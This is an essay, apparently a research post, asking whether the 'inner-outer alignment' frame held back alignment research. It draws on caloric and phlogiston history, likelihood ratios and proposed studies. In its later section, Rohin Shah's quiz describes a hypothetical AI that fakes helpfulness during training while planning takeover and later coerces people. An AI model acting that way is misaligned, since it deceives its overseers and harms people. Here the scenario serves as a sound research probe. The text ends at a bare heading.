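He was wrong about what happens to the heat. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of work produces, and physicists came to accept that an engine uses up heat when it does work. The ideal engine therefore passes on only 75 of its 100 units, and the supposedly better one passes on 70. If the better engine drives the ideal one backwards, the boiler ends up as it began, the condenser has lost 5 units of heat, and 5 units of work have appeared. The energy now balances, so Carnot's reason for calling the arrangement impossible no longer works. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson supplied another, the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids a machine whose only effect is to turn heat from a single body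 into work. With that law in place Carnot's conclusion stands. (In modern terms the ideal engine's efficiency is 1 minus the cold temperature divided by the hot one. A condenser at 300 kelvin and a boiler at 400 give 1 − 300/400, or 25%.)

Caloric may even have helped Carnot. *Age of Invention* points out that caloric was supposed to be matter, which scientists already believed could not be created or destroyed, so Carnot was in effect assuming something close to the conservation of energy. But Norton traces much of Carnot's method to his father Lazare's work on machines, which relied on collisions between perfectly hard bodies, another idea that physicists later gave up. Norton thinks we can't know whether Carnot would have looked for a general theory of heat engines at all without his father's work as a model. Similarly, if someone using the inner-outer frame got a good result in alignment,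 the frame may have had little to do with it.

It can also be argued that caloric did harm. *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics* (Mendoza, 1961) sets out the standard story, in which Count Rumford's experiments on boring cannon in 1798 and Humphry Davy's on rubbing ice in 1799 had already shown that work can create heat. That shouldn't be possible if heat is an indestructible fluid, but another half-century passed before Joule made his accurate measurements. If belief in caloric caused the delay, it slowed the progress of physics.

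Physicists still did useful work while caloric was accepted. Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned from caloric that a sound wave heats the air it compresses, which helped to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound. Carnot changed his mind about caloric and wrote in private notes that heat is motion. About ten years passed before Émile Clapeyron developed the ideas in Carnot's book, and roughly another ten before Thomson came across Clapeyron's work, but this delay had more to do with neglect of the book than with the mistaken belief that heat is a fluid. On the whole, caloric looks like a framework that was outgrown, though nobody can rule out that it did some harm.

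### Was phlogiston abandoned too early?

In the dispute over phlogiston, the framework accused of doing harm is the one that won, the oxygen theory. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials and rusting metals give off a substance called phlogiston. On this view, a metal was a combination of phlogiston and a powdery "calx", now called an oxide. In the 1770s and 1780s, Antoine Lavoisier argued instead that burning and rusting take in oxygen. The philosopher Hasok Chang thinks that chemists dropped phlogiston too soon, and that chemistry would have done better with both frameworks.

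Alan Musgrave had used Lakatos's test to reach the opposite verdict in 1976. In his account, phlogiston theory was progressive until 1783, when Joseph Priestley predicted that heating lead calx in "inflammable air" (hydrogen), which he took to be pure phlogiston, would turn the calx back into lead. It did, and much of the gas vanished. Lavoisier replied that oxygen from the calx must have combined with the gas to make water. Priestley had done the experiment over water, so he would not have noticed the extra water. When he repeated it over mercury, he found the water. Musgrave argued that from then on phlogiston's supporters only patched their theory, and that chemists were right to abandon it.

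Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, questions whether the oxygen theory made new predictions of its own. Lavoisier had expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid, and he proposed that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen only after Henry Cavendish's experiments had unexpectedly produced water. Musgrave also credits Lavoisier with predicting that iron rusting in water gives off hydrogen, but Cavendish's version of phlogiston implied the same thing. Lavoisier was wrongly confident that hydrochloric acid contains oxygen. His account of burning depended on caloric, which he thought oxygen gas released as heat, so it had trouble explaining gunpowder, which burns without oxygen gas. Chang concludes that Lakatos's test gives an ambiguous result here. He makes a good case, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to apply the test to alignment, where the record is much shorter and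 the predictions much vaguer.

Chang's claim about what chemistry lost is weaker. In a 2012 book, he argued that chemists who kept phlogiston might have made faster progress on energy and electricity, and might have helped physicists reach discoveries such as radioactivity sooner. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, objects that there was no single phlogiston system to keep. Priestley, Cavendish and Richard Kirwan disagreed about what phlogiston was, and most ideas linking it to electricity conflicted with all three men's views. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on those links, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better. Kusch argues that a critic must show that the promising version had a realistic chance of catching on at the time.

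Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, also thinks the benefits Chang attributes to keeping phlogiston were unlikely, but he argues that chemists could rationally have kept it or dropped it. If he is right, showing that it was reasonable to keep working on a neglected idea doesn't show that it was unreasonable to stop.

Phlogiston may not have disappeared completely. Chemistry World's review of the 2012 book reports Chang's conclusion that scientists in effect brought it back under different names. Some chemists had accepted oxygen to account for weights while keeping phlogiston for what we would now call energy. To the extent that chemists later studied the same thing under the name of energy, chemistry lost less by dropping phlogiston than it seems.

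### What each history would leave behind

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any framework. The table shows the answers to expect if it was harmful, if people outgrew it, and if it is still useful.

| Question | Harmful | Outgrown | Still useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do its results survive translation into the new vocabulary? | Fewer do, because many mattered only to its users | Most do | Most do, but the translation is clumsier |
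| Did rivals go without support, or were they unproductive? | They lacked people, money or a fair hearing | They had a fair chance and produced little at the time | They have had a fair chance and still produce less |
| How quickly did users revise it when it failed? | Slowly, or only with patches | Fairly quickly once good evidence arrived | Quickly, and the revisions lead to new results |
| Did progress rise among people who left? | Yes, using tools they already had | Yes, but mainly after new tools or discoveries | No, or only briefly |
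| What happened to its problems? | Many dissolved after people had worked on them for years | Its users solved many, and successors kept others under new names | Its users are still solving them |

If a framework's results can be translated into its successor's terms, that is good evidence that the work wasn't all wasted, but weaker evidence that the framework did no harm. Cavendish came close to giving such a translation for phlogiston and oxygen chemistry when he said that adding oxygen to a body "comes to the same thing" as removing its phlogiston and adding water. Chemists could therefore keep many of the phlogiston experiments, but the translation doesn't show which experiments they would have done without the phlogiston theory.

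The order of events can help show whether a framework's rivals went without support. In the early 1790s, German supporters of phlogiston claimed that freshly made mercury calx gives off no oxygen when heated. Kusch recounts how Sigismund Hermbstädt answered them in 1793 by running the experiment before more than a dozen witnesses, including his opponents' students. He used some calx that his opponents had sent him and offered them his own to test. He found oxygen every time, and most of the resistance soon collapsed. Chang mentions two German holdouts whom other chemists had "virtually ostracized" by about 1796. Ostracism before the test would have been much better evidence that phlogiston never got a fair hearing.

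Quickly revising a theory can be a good or bad sign. After the water experiments, Priestley soon stopped identifying hydrogen with pure phlogiston and adopted Cavendish's view that hydrogen was water combined with phlogiston. One historian could praise him for responding to evidence and another call the change a patch. Lakatos's distinction is useful here because it depends on whether the revised theory led to anything new.

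People who leave a framework are not a random sample, so their later success may reflect their ability or when they chose to leave. They may also leave for reasons unrelated to its merits. In 1807 Davy complained of the "imperial despotism of oxygen" and considered returning to phlogiston. Kusch cites a suggestion that patriotism played a part, since Britain was at war with France, and notes that Davy dropped the project when the war ended. The comparison is more informative if people left at different times for outside reasons, such as a change of employer.

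A problem dissolves when researchers give up the assumption that created it. Nobody now tries to find out how much caloric a body contains, for example. A problem is only renamed if later researchers still have to answer it, as physicists still had to explain why melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. Other problems are solved within the old framework. Carnot worked out how much work heat can do, although his proof needed correcting. Dissolved problems are the best sign of wasted effort, provided that researchers could have spotted the bad assumption earlier.

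### Multiplying the evidence

Each answer shifts the odds between two hypotheses by a likelihood ratio. To compare harmful with outgrown, divide the probability of the observation if the frame was harmful by its probability if the frame was outgrown. A ratio above 1 favours harm. The rule for combining them is

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

and it is valid only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis. That means that once we assume the frame was harmful, for example, learning one answer should not make another more or less likely.

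All the probabilities in this example are invented:

| Observation | If harmful | If outgrown | If still useful | Harmful ÷ outgrown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals lacked support | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Most results survive translation | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Progress soon rose among people who left | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 |
| All three, if independent | 0.144 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 3 |

If the frame is equally likely at the start to have been harmful or merely outgrown, the evidence brings the odds to 1 × 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, or 3 to 1 for harm. The probability of harm is then 75% if those are the only two possibilities. If the frame might also still be useful, and all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability of harm is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.048 + 0.024), or about 67%. The probability that the frame was merely outgrown is about 22%, and the probability that it is still useful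 is about 11%.

The calculation makes it clear exactly where people disagree. A defender of the frame who accepts all three observations may still think promising young approaches almost always lack support, whatever the dominant frame is like. The first ratio would then be close to 1, and the odds would fall from 3:1 to about 1.5:1. The ratios also depend on the baseline, since "harmful" means worse than some particular alternative. People should preferably choose the ratios before looking at the evidence, because it is easy to pick three plausible numbers that give the answer they already had.

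Dependence between observations can distort the result more than a badly chosen ratio. Suppose the first and third observations come from the same few people, who left the frame and now promote an alternative. They report that they used to lack support and are doing much better now. Anyone who complains about lacking support is then quite likely to report progress too. Given the complaint, the probability of also hearing about rising progress might be 0.9 if the frame was harmful and 0.6 if it was outgrown. The third ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 instead of 3, and the product is 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5. With only two hypotheses, the probability of harm falls from 75% to 60%.

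In the extreme case, the report of rising progress only restates the first complaint. Its likelihood ratio is then 1 and the total is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, so three pieces of evidence that seemed to make harm three times as likely as the alternative leave the odds unchanged. Dependence can also make evidence stronger than the separate ratios imply, as it would if neglected rivals and sudden progress among researchers who left the frame would hardly ever occur together unless the frame was harmful.

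## What studies could test the accusation?

Most of the evidence about the inner-outer frame comes from a few people who were already arguing about it. Researchers could collect better evidence in at least six ways, all of which have precedents in other fields:

| Study | What researchers would compare | Charges it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Natural experiment | Work on a topic before and after a leading user of the frame leaves it | Blocked alternatives, diverted effort |
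| Teaching experiment | Newcomers who learn different frames | Confusion, diverted effort, distorted beliefs about difficulty, unfair dismissal |
| Agreement test | Different researchers' answers about the same failures | Confusion |
| Tracing texts | What people wrote, rejected and dropped before and after 2019 | Unfair dismissal, diverted effort, some blocked alternatives |
| Dated forecasts | Predictions by supporters of rival frames | Distorted beliefs about difficulty |
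| Date-limited language models | Ratings of the options open in 2019, by models trained on text up to different years | None directly, but they could help to show whether people could have seen an alternative's promise |

### When a leading scientist dies

A natural experiment uses an event that changes one thing for reasons unrelated to the question. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used the deaths of eminent scientists. Of the 12,935 elite life scientists on their list, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of the 452 had recently published as head of a laboratory, the researchers gathered other papers on the same subject, using keywords and the words in titles and abstracts. This produced 3,076 small subfields.

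For comparison, they took 31,142 subfields belonging to 5,809 eminent scientists who had not died. They matched the two sets on the journal and year of the original paper, its number of authors and citations, and the scientist's age. They then measured how much activity changed after a death and subtracted the change over the same years in the matched subfields.

After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the total rose by about 5%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Non-collaborators' papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while their papers in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of the additional authors came from outside the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research and mostly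 did not cite the dead scientist.

The stars had rarely had the power to keep outsiders out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous figure. If something similar happened in alignment, a search for hostile reviews would miss most of the harm, because the researchers who were put off never submitted anything.

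The deaths did not clearly make science as a whole more productive. The newcomers' total output stayed the same, so they had moved from other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues say the implications for social welfare are ambiguous, and suggest that gatekeeping may even help a very young field, as alignment was in 2019, to build on shared assumptions.

Alignment researchers could study departures instead of deaths. People leave topics when they change employers, and funders sometimes disappear suddenly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund stopped supporting alignment researchers for reasons unrelated to their ideas. An analyst could pick a prominent user of the inner-outer frame who left, count how much other people wrote about how training forms values before and after the departure, and compare the change with that in similar topics whose leading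 researchers stayed.

The main weakness is the small number of cases. With ten departures instead of 452 deaths, the margin of error would be roughly seven times as wide, and other people's output would have to rise by nearly half to be distinguishable from chance. Researchers may also leave a topic because they have lost faith in it, in which case the topic may have been about to change anyway. A departure also removes a person's reputation and energy, not only their frame.

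### One subject taught two ways

In *Genetic Determinism in the Genetics Curriculum*, Jamieson and Radick (2017) tested whether students would be less inclined to treat genes as destiny if they learned genetics as Weldon, Mendel's critic, might have taught it. Twenty-eight humanities students at the University of Leeds took nine lectures that stressed the environment and development from the start and never mentioned Mendel's peas. In the first lecture, they saw a diagram of the many causes of heart disease and had to say which gene was the "gene for" it. A comparison group of 28 biology students took the university's standard introductory course, which begins with Mendel.

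Both groups answered the same questionnaire before and after their course. A lower score means less belief that genes determine what people are like:

| Course | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Weldon's emphasis | −3.87 | −6.75 |
| Mendel's emphasis | −4.46 | −4.29 |

The fall of 2.88 points was statistically significant, but the rise of 0.17 was not. Both groups improved by about one mark on a 16-question test of genetics knowledge, so the students on the Weldonian course did not seem to learn less by starting with the complications.

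This was not a randomized experiment. The university would not let Jamieson and Radick interfere with biology students' degrees, so they recruited volunteers from the humanities. The groups therefore differed in subject and year of study. They also had different teachers and courses of different lengths (the standard one had 33 lectures). Jamieson taught the new course herself, and her students may have worked out which answers she hoped for. Answers to the questions on genetic determinism were only weakly consistent with one another (internal consistency was 0.47, and researchers usually want at least 0.7). Nobody checked whether the change lasted.

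Jamieson and Radick acknowledge most of these problems and describe a better study that would randomly assign students to courses of the same length and format. BSCS's *Honoring the Complexity of Genetics*, a later project page from a science education organization, reports similar preliminary evidence that belief in genetic determinism can rise or fall depending on how teachers present genetics.

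Organizers could assign people new to alignment at random to courses built on different frames. Judges who don't know who took which course could then score the research proposals the participants write. Proposals are closer than attitudes to what the critics complain about. The main weakness is that a course lasts days or weeks, while alignment researchers spend years among colleagues and funders who share a vocabulary. A frame could therefore narrow the whole field over several years even if a short course had little effect on beginners.

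### Do people sort the same failure the same way?

If the frame has left researchers confused about its terms, they should disagree about which failures are outer and which are inner. But the raw percentage on which they agree can mislead, because two people who are guessing will also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

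Suppose two researchers each sort the same 100 failures, and each calls half of them outer and half inner. By chance, both would say "outer" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the failures and "inner" for another 25%, so they would agree on 50%. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Now suppose each researcher calls 80% of the failures inner. Chance agreement is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06.

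Psychiatrists use kappa to measure how well clinicians agree on a diagnosis. In field trials for the 2013 edition of the main American diagnostic manual, the fifth, pairs of clinicians interviewed the same patients separately. Their kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression. A low kappa for "inner alignment" wouldn't by itself be a reason to give up the frame, just as few people would conclude from the depression result that psychiatrists should stop using the idea of depression.

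A study could ask 50 alignment researchers to classify 40 short descriptions of failures as inner or outer, then give them all the same definitions and ask them to classify the failures again. Rohin Shah's quiz was an informal test of this kind. If kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the researchers had mostly been using different definitions, which is easy to fix. If it stayed near 0.3, the distinction would be hard to apply. The failures should be chosen at random from real systems, because clear examples like the CoinRun agent would make the frame look more reliable than it is.

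Agreement tests can't show that the frame is useful, because people can agree on how to apply a useless distinction. A high kappa would rule out one kind of confusion, but researchers who sorted every failure identically might still believe that a trained system must want its reward. The study would also need separate questions about what each system will do next.

### Who cites whom, and why

The easiest way to trace the frame's effect is to count mentions of it, as Adam Shimi did with links to the 2019 paper. But this would overstate the frame's influence if some mentions are criticisms, courtesies, or new names for work the writer would have done anyway. Turner's essay against the frame, for example, mentions inner alignment constantly. The count would also miss any researcher who abandoned a project because it seemed to leave inner alignment unsolved, but never wrote about it.

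A citation study is more useful if it records who cites a paper. *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) compares a famous 2002 paper on regenerating heart muscle with a 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy. The heart paper received 55% of its citations within five years, and its later citations came from teams and subfields no more distant than its early ones. Other laboratories could not replicate the early findings in this area, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 related papers. The immunotherapy paper received only 12% of its citations in its first five years, but increasingly distant teams and subfields went on to cite it, and one of the researchers behind it later shared a Nobel Prize.

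Kang and colleagues then examined 28,504 biomedical subfields. For each, they measured the distance between citing and cited authors in the network of scientific collaboration. They counted a subfield as collapsed if its citations fell over two years by an amount in the most extreme 0.5% of all such changes. By this measure, 4,480 subfields collapsed. Subfields where the distance was one standard deviation below average had 74% higher odds of collapse than those where it was one standard deviation above (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%).

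These figures would be a poor basis for judging any single idea. Among the tenth of subfields with the least spread, 77.5% had not collapsed by age 20, compared with 90.9% of the tenth with the most. A collapse is also only a loss of attention. People may stop citing a subfield because it was wrong, because they solved its problems, or because something more exciting came along. Shimi found far more links to the 2019 paper on the Alignment Forum than citations on Google Scholar, which suggests that its influence initially stayed mostly within the alignment community, but we would expect that of almost any idea in a small field that publishes on its own forum.

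In a better study, two people who don't know its purpose would read a random sample of posts, replies and grant decisions from 2017 to 2022 and record how each writer used the frame. When a writer rejected a proposal because it left inner alignment unsolved, they would also record whether the proposal had claimed to solve the whole problem. Kappa would measure how well the two readers agreed. Radomski and colleagues used a similar method when they read 1940s articles for any discussion of bacteria as a cause of ulcers.

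Private conversations would still be missing, and many funding decisions come without stated reasons. A more serious difficulty is that GPT-3 and ChatGPT both appeared between 2019 and the end of 2022, so the new models, rather than the frame, could have changed what researchers wrote about during those years.

### Predictions with a date on them

Supporters of rival frames could also write down their predictions before an experiment is run. Supporters of two theories of consciousness did this in a project by the Cogitate Consortium, which published its main results in *Nature* in 2025. The two sides agreed on predictions that would distinguish their theories, and other researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. Each theory got some predictions right and some important ones wrong. Neither side gave up its theory, but both now have specific failures to explain.

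The Brier score is a simple way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a supporter of the inner-outer frame gives an 80% chance that interpretability researchers will find a general search procedure inside a particular language model by a set date, and a critic gives 30%. If the researchers find one, the supporter scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the critic scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If they don't, the supporter scores 0.64 and the critic 0.09.

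Turner came fairly close to making such a forecast when he gave himself a year to get results from the chisel view. A better version would define what counts as a result in advance and have someone else judge whether it was achieved. To test the claim that the frame distorts beliefs about difficulty, the questions should include concrete tasks, such as whether a given training method will keep a model honest in situations unlike its training. If people who use the frame repeatedly predict failure and the method works, either the frame is making them too pessimistic or pessimists are choosing the frame. Collecting forecasts from the same people before and after they learn the frame would help separate these explanations.

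Good forecasters may also do well whatever frame they use, so each side needs many forecasters and many questions. The frame consists mostly of definitions, so its supporters can disagree about what it predicts. If they gave probabilities from 10% to 90% for the same event, their average score would be weak evidence about the frame. Forecasts made now also can't show what researchers would have done after 2019 without the frame.

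### Language models without hindsight

People who assess the options of 2019 can't forget what happened later, but a language model trained only on text from before June 2019 would contain no information about later events. Researchers have built several models of this general kind, mostly for studying history and financial markets.

Telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date would be much easier, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that this did not work. It tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. If the instruction had worked, a model should have done equally well on questions resolved before and after its training data ended. Similarly, telling Fischhoff's students to ignore an outcome didn't remove its influence.

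Choosing an older model by its stated cutoff date isn't safe either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events from a few months after that date. A model's release date is a more reliable limit, as long as nobody has since added newer information to its instructions. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, is easily old enough, but it could not assess a research proposal.

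*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match for alignment, a set of twelve small models, each trained from scratch on web pages collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. The 2018 model's training data therefore predates the 2019 paper. Yan and colleagues asked the models whether news headlines about companies were good or bad for the company's share price. Ratings from models dated the year before the headline were linked to a difference of 28.3 basis points (0.283%) in the next day's return. When the 2024 model rated the same headlines, the difference rose to 33.0 basis points. The gap suggests how much a model gains from training data that covers what happened next.

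Researchers could apply the same comparison to alignment. They could describe in neutral words several lines of work that were open in 2019, including the inner-outer frame, the reward-result gap and the chisel view. They could then ask the 2018 and 2024 models to rate how promising each was. If only the later model favoured the chisel view, that would suggest that its appeal depends on hindsight.

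At present the ratings would be worthless because these models are far too weak. Yan and colleagues report scores of about 23% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing would give 25%. There is no obvious reason a large laboratory couldn't train a far more capable model on text from before June 2019, but it would be expensive and would have only one narrow use here.

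Keeping out later information would also take great care. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on books and records from 1700 to 1913. They had to remove library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes that modern archives had added. When they taught the model to hold a conversation, they used example answers whose words all came from the historical texts, apart from a short list of common function words. They point out that the model in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which was trained on text from before 1931, could still name the US president of 1936. For alignment, the gap between the cutoff and the events in question is months instead of years, so even a little leakage could spoil the result.

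*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its date-limited models as a conservative lower bound on how much anyone could have predicted. The same applies here. If a capable model trained only on text up to 2018 rated the chisel view as promising, that would be good evidence that people could have seen its promise too, but a low rating might only mean that the model is bad at evaluating research.

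### A study with 300 newcomers

The teaching experiment can test more of the charges than the other designs can, and it needs no rare event or new technology. A full version could work as follows.

The organizers recruit 300 people who know machine learning but have read little about alignment, excluding anyone who can already explain what a mesa-optimizer is. A computer randomly assigns 100 of them to each of three online courses. One course uses the inner-outer frame, one uses the reward-result gap, and one uses loss as chisel. All three last ten hours and cover the same experiments. A supporter of each frame writes its course, and a critic checks it for unfairness. The same teachers take turns teaching all three.

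**Main outcome.** After the course, each participant has two days to write a two-page research proposal. They work without AI assistants, because current models were trained on the whole dispute and would introduce every frame to every group. An editor then replaces terms like "inner alignment" and "chisel" with plain descriptions. Of the thirty judges, ten use the inner-outer frame, ten are critics of it, and ten are machine learning researchers who have taken no side. Each proposal goes to one judge of each kind, so every judge reads 30. Judges score each proposal from 0 to 10 for how useful its results would be, if the project succeeded, to alignment researchers who don't share its assumptions. They also guess which course the writer took. If they are right much more than a third of the time, the editing has failed to hide the frame.

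**Other outcomes.** Three short tasks cover charges that the proposals might miss:

- Participants review five proposals by other people. One is a modest reward-learning project that doesn't claim to make AI safe by itself. The organizers count how many participants reject it because it leaves some other problem unsolved.
- They say what several trained systems would do if they could seize control of their own reward. Half of the participants in each group see the word "reward", and the other half see Ryan Greenblatt's replacement, "thing that resulted in reinforcement". If only the first half expect the systems to want it, the word is causing the confusion.
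- They estimate how hard alignment is, then read an argument that developers don't need an objective that withstands unlimited optimization, and estimate again.

The main comparison should be between the inner-outer group and the reward-result gap group, because researchers in 2019 could plausibly have adopted the gap instead. The organizers would fix in advance the smallest difference they care about. A reasonable choice is 0.4 standard deviations, which would put the average proposal in one group above about 66% of those in the other. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.28 standard deviations either side of the observed difference. That gives three possible results:

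| Lead of the reward-result gap group over the inner-outer group | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| More than 0.28 | Counts against the frame's defenders, since the interval excludes zero |
| Less than 0.12, or a deficit | Counts against the critics, since the interval excludes a lead of 0.4 |
| Between 0.12 and 0.28 | Counts against neither side |

The study has about an 81% chance of producing the first result if the true lead is 0.4, and the same chance of producing the second if there is no true difference. The lead should count against the defenders only if it also appears in the scores from judges who use the inner-outer frame. Otherwise it may only show that critics like proposals that resemble their own.

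Comparing the chisel group with the inner-outer group would test Turner's advice about what to teach people now. If the chisel group did much better than the inner-outer group but the reward-result gap group did not, that would be good evidence for his advice. It would not be good evidence that the field did worse than it would otherwise have done, because the chisel view was not clearly available in 2019. If the chisel group did no better than the inner-outer group, that would count against his advice too.

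The other outcomes could count against either side regardless of the main one. If 30% of the inner-outer group and 10% of the reward-result gap group rejected the reward-learning project for leaving another problem unsolved, defenders would have to accept that the frame encourages unfair dismissal, even if its users wrote excellent proposals. If the two rates were nearly equal, critics would need to find their evidence in the writing of experienced researchers.

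The judges might not be able to tell which proposals would lead to useful work. To check, the organizers could fund 30 randomly chosen projects and have new judges score the results a year later. If the early scores didn't predict the later ones, the main outcome would mean very little.

People who join the study now will also have used language models for years, so they can't stand in for the newcomers of 2019. They will have no senior colleagues to impress or funders to persuade, and Azoulay and colleagues' findings suggest that much of the pressure comes from these groups. If the results favored the defenders, critics could still fairly argue that the frame blocked alternatives across the field, but they could no longer argue that learning it makes individual newcomers choose much worse projects.

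## How does the accusation fare on the evidence available now?

The available evidence consists of one informal quiz, a dated record of what researchers worked on, some recent training results, and the memories of people who were there. Nobody has run the study with 300 newcomers, or anything close to it.

### Two descriptions of one failure

Around 2022 Rohin Shah gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers two scenarios and asked whether each was an outer or an inner failure. In the first, developers train an AI to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers check each request and merge it if it is useful, which earns the AI a reward. The programmers never make a mistake during training. After deployment, the AI builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless lines.

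The second scenario is the same, except that the AI noticed during training that it was being trained, and it wrote useful code to make people think it was helpful while already planning to take over.

A majority called the first scenario an outer failure, and almost everyone called the second an inner failure. These answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario only adds information to the first. Anyone who is sure that the second is an inner failure should call the first either inner or unclear.

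Shah tried several definitions that the researchers might have had in mind, and none of them produces their pattern of answers:

| Way of classifying | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' quick answers | Mostly outer | Almost all inner |
| By objective, if the objective is how well the code does its job, as a programmer judges it | Inner | Inner |
| By objective, if the objective is the chance that a programmer merges the code | Outer | Outer |
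| By training feedback, if good feedback means rewarding only good code | Inner | Inner |
| By training feedback, if the AI must also have written the code for good reasons | Unclear | Outer |

The two definitions based on the objective disagree about a situation that never came up in training, in which a captive programmer merges worthless code. Nobody had decided what reward that should earn. CoinRun avoids this difficulty because a program assigns the reward.

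Shah suspected that people had responded to the wording. The first description covers only the training process, which suggests "outer", and the second describes what the model was thinking, which suggests "inner". He also thought they might have counted any deliberate deception as inner. He considered two more charitable explanations less likely: that people assumed he had told them everything relevant, or that they considered deception very improbable until he mentioned it. One commenter said the second was basically how they had reasoned. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the first AI wasn't deceiving anyone can sensibly answer "outer" as a best guess, then "inner" after learning that the AI was deceptive. They would still need a definition under which deception turns an outer failure into an inner one.

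Three other commenters, who had more time to think than the people who took the quiz, disagreed with one another. One called both scenarios inner alignment failures, another leaned towards treating both as mistakes in specifying the reward, and a third thought each was a failure of both kinds. Each commenter gave the same answer for both scenarios, so the extra time may have made them consistent, though it did not lead them to a common definition.

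This is the most direct evidence for any of the five charges, and it shows fairly well that quick judgements about "outer" and "inner" were unreliable. It is much weaker evidence of harm. Shah noted that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed the scenarios, and he was much less confident that they would be confused if they had time to think. He also didn't ask any question that would reveal the more damaging confusion, such as "Do you expect an AI trained on a reward to want the reward?"

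He advised researchers to stop sorting failures this way and to use the split, if at all, to structure a plan. Even then he would avoid the two terms, which "seem to mislead people in practice", and talk instead about things like the quality of feedback and the range of training data.

But changing the vocabulary can also cause confusion. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) described learned goals in language closer to that of mainstream machine learning, as a failure of robustness. Richard Ngo (*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, 2026) thinks this translation left alignment researchers more confused. The word "misgeneralization" suggests that the training data had one correct generalization and the agent missed it, but Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that "correct generalization" isn't well defined. In the CoinRun levels, for example, only the designers'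 intentions favour "get the coin" over "go right".

### Work that went ahead anyway

The charge that the frame blocked alternatives can be checked, at least for the alternatives people pursued. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) traces the largest, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the first model to score well with the second. OpenAI researchers began with agents learning simple behaviours in toy environments, then moved on to language models, and by 2022 had produced InstructGPT. OpenAI's human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. DeepMind built a similar system called Sparrow, and Anthropic trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless.

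Anthropic then handed much of the judging to AI. In its Constitutional AI method, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and an AI judge replaces the human who compares answers on harmlessness. Anthropic published the method in December 2022, the same month Turner's essay appeared.

So the frame did not stop researchers from shaping models through training while it was at its most influential. This work does partly belong to the frame, as a critic could point out, since developers first build an objective meant to capture what people want and then optimize it. But they knew that the reward was flawed and that optimizing it too hard makes answers worse. To limit how far the model could exploit it, they commonly added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This is closer to Turner's picture of reward as a chisel than to robust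 grading, even if few of them would have described it that way.

Shard theory, Turner and Pope's account of how values form, is nearer to the space of solutions that Pope says researchers walled off. It got a hearing quickly, and by December 2022 other people were summarizing and criticizing it. On 3 January 2023, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, to which Turner belonged, publicized his essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. The list of later posts under the essay shows that by March 2024 it was also linked from the strategy curriculum of MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers. One reader who was planning a video on inner and outer alignment decided to cover other frames as well after reading the essay.

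In 2024, Ngo complained in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that shard theory is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought its literal content mostly restated what many machine learning researchers assume by default, that a network is a collection of heuristics. The reader who was planning the video had the impression that some people regarded shard theory as a dead end, but thought it still deserved investigation. Both objections are to the idea itself, and neither is that it fails an outer or inner test.

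If the frame blocked work on how training forms values, it most likely did so in the three and a half years between the 2019 paper and Turner's essay. Neither Turner nor Pope names anyone who started such work and gave it up because of the frame. But people it discouraged from starting would have left no trace, so the charge remains possible for this period, though it is hard to defend for the years since.

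### Turner's year

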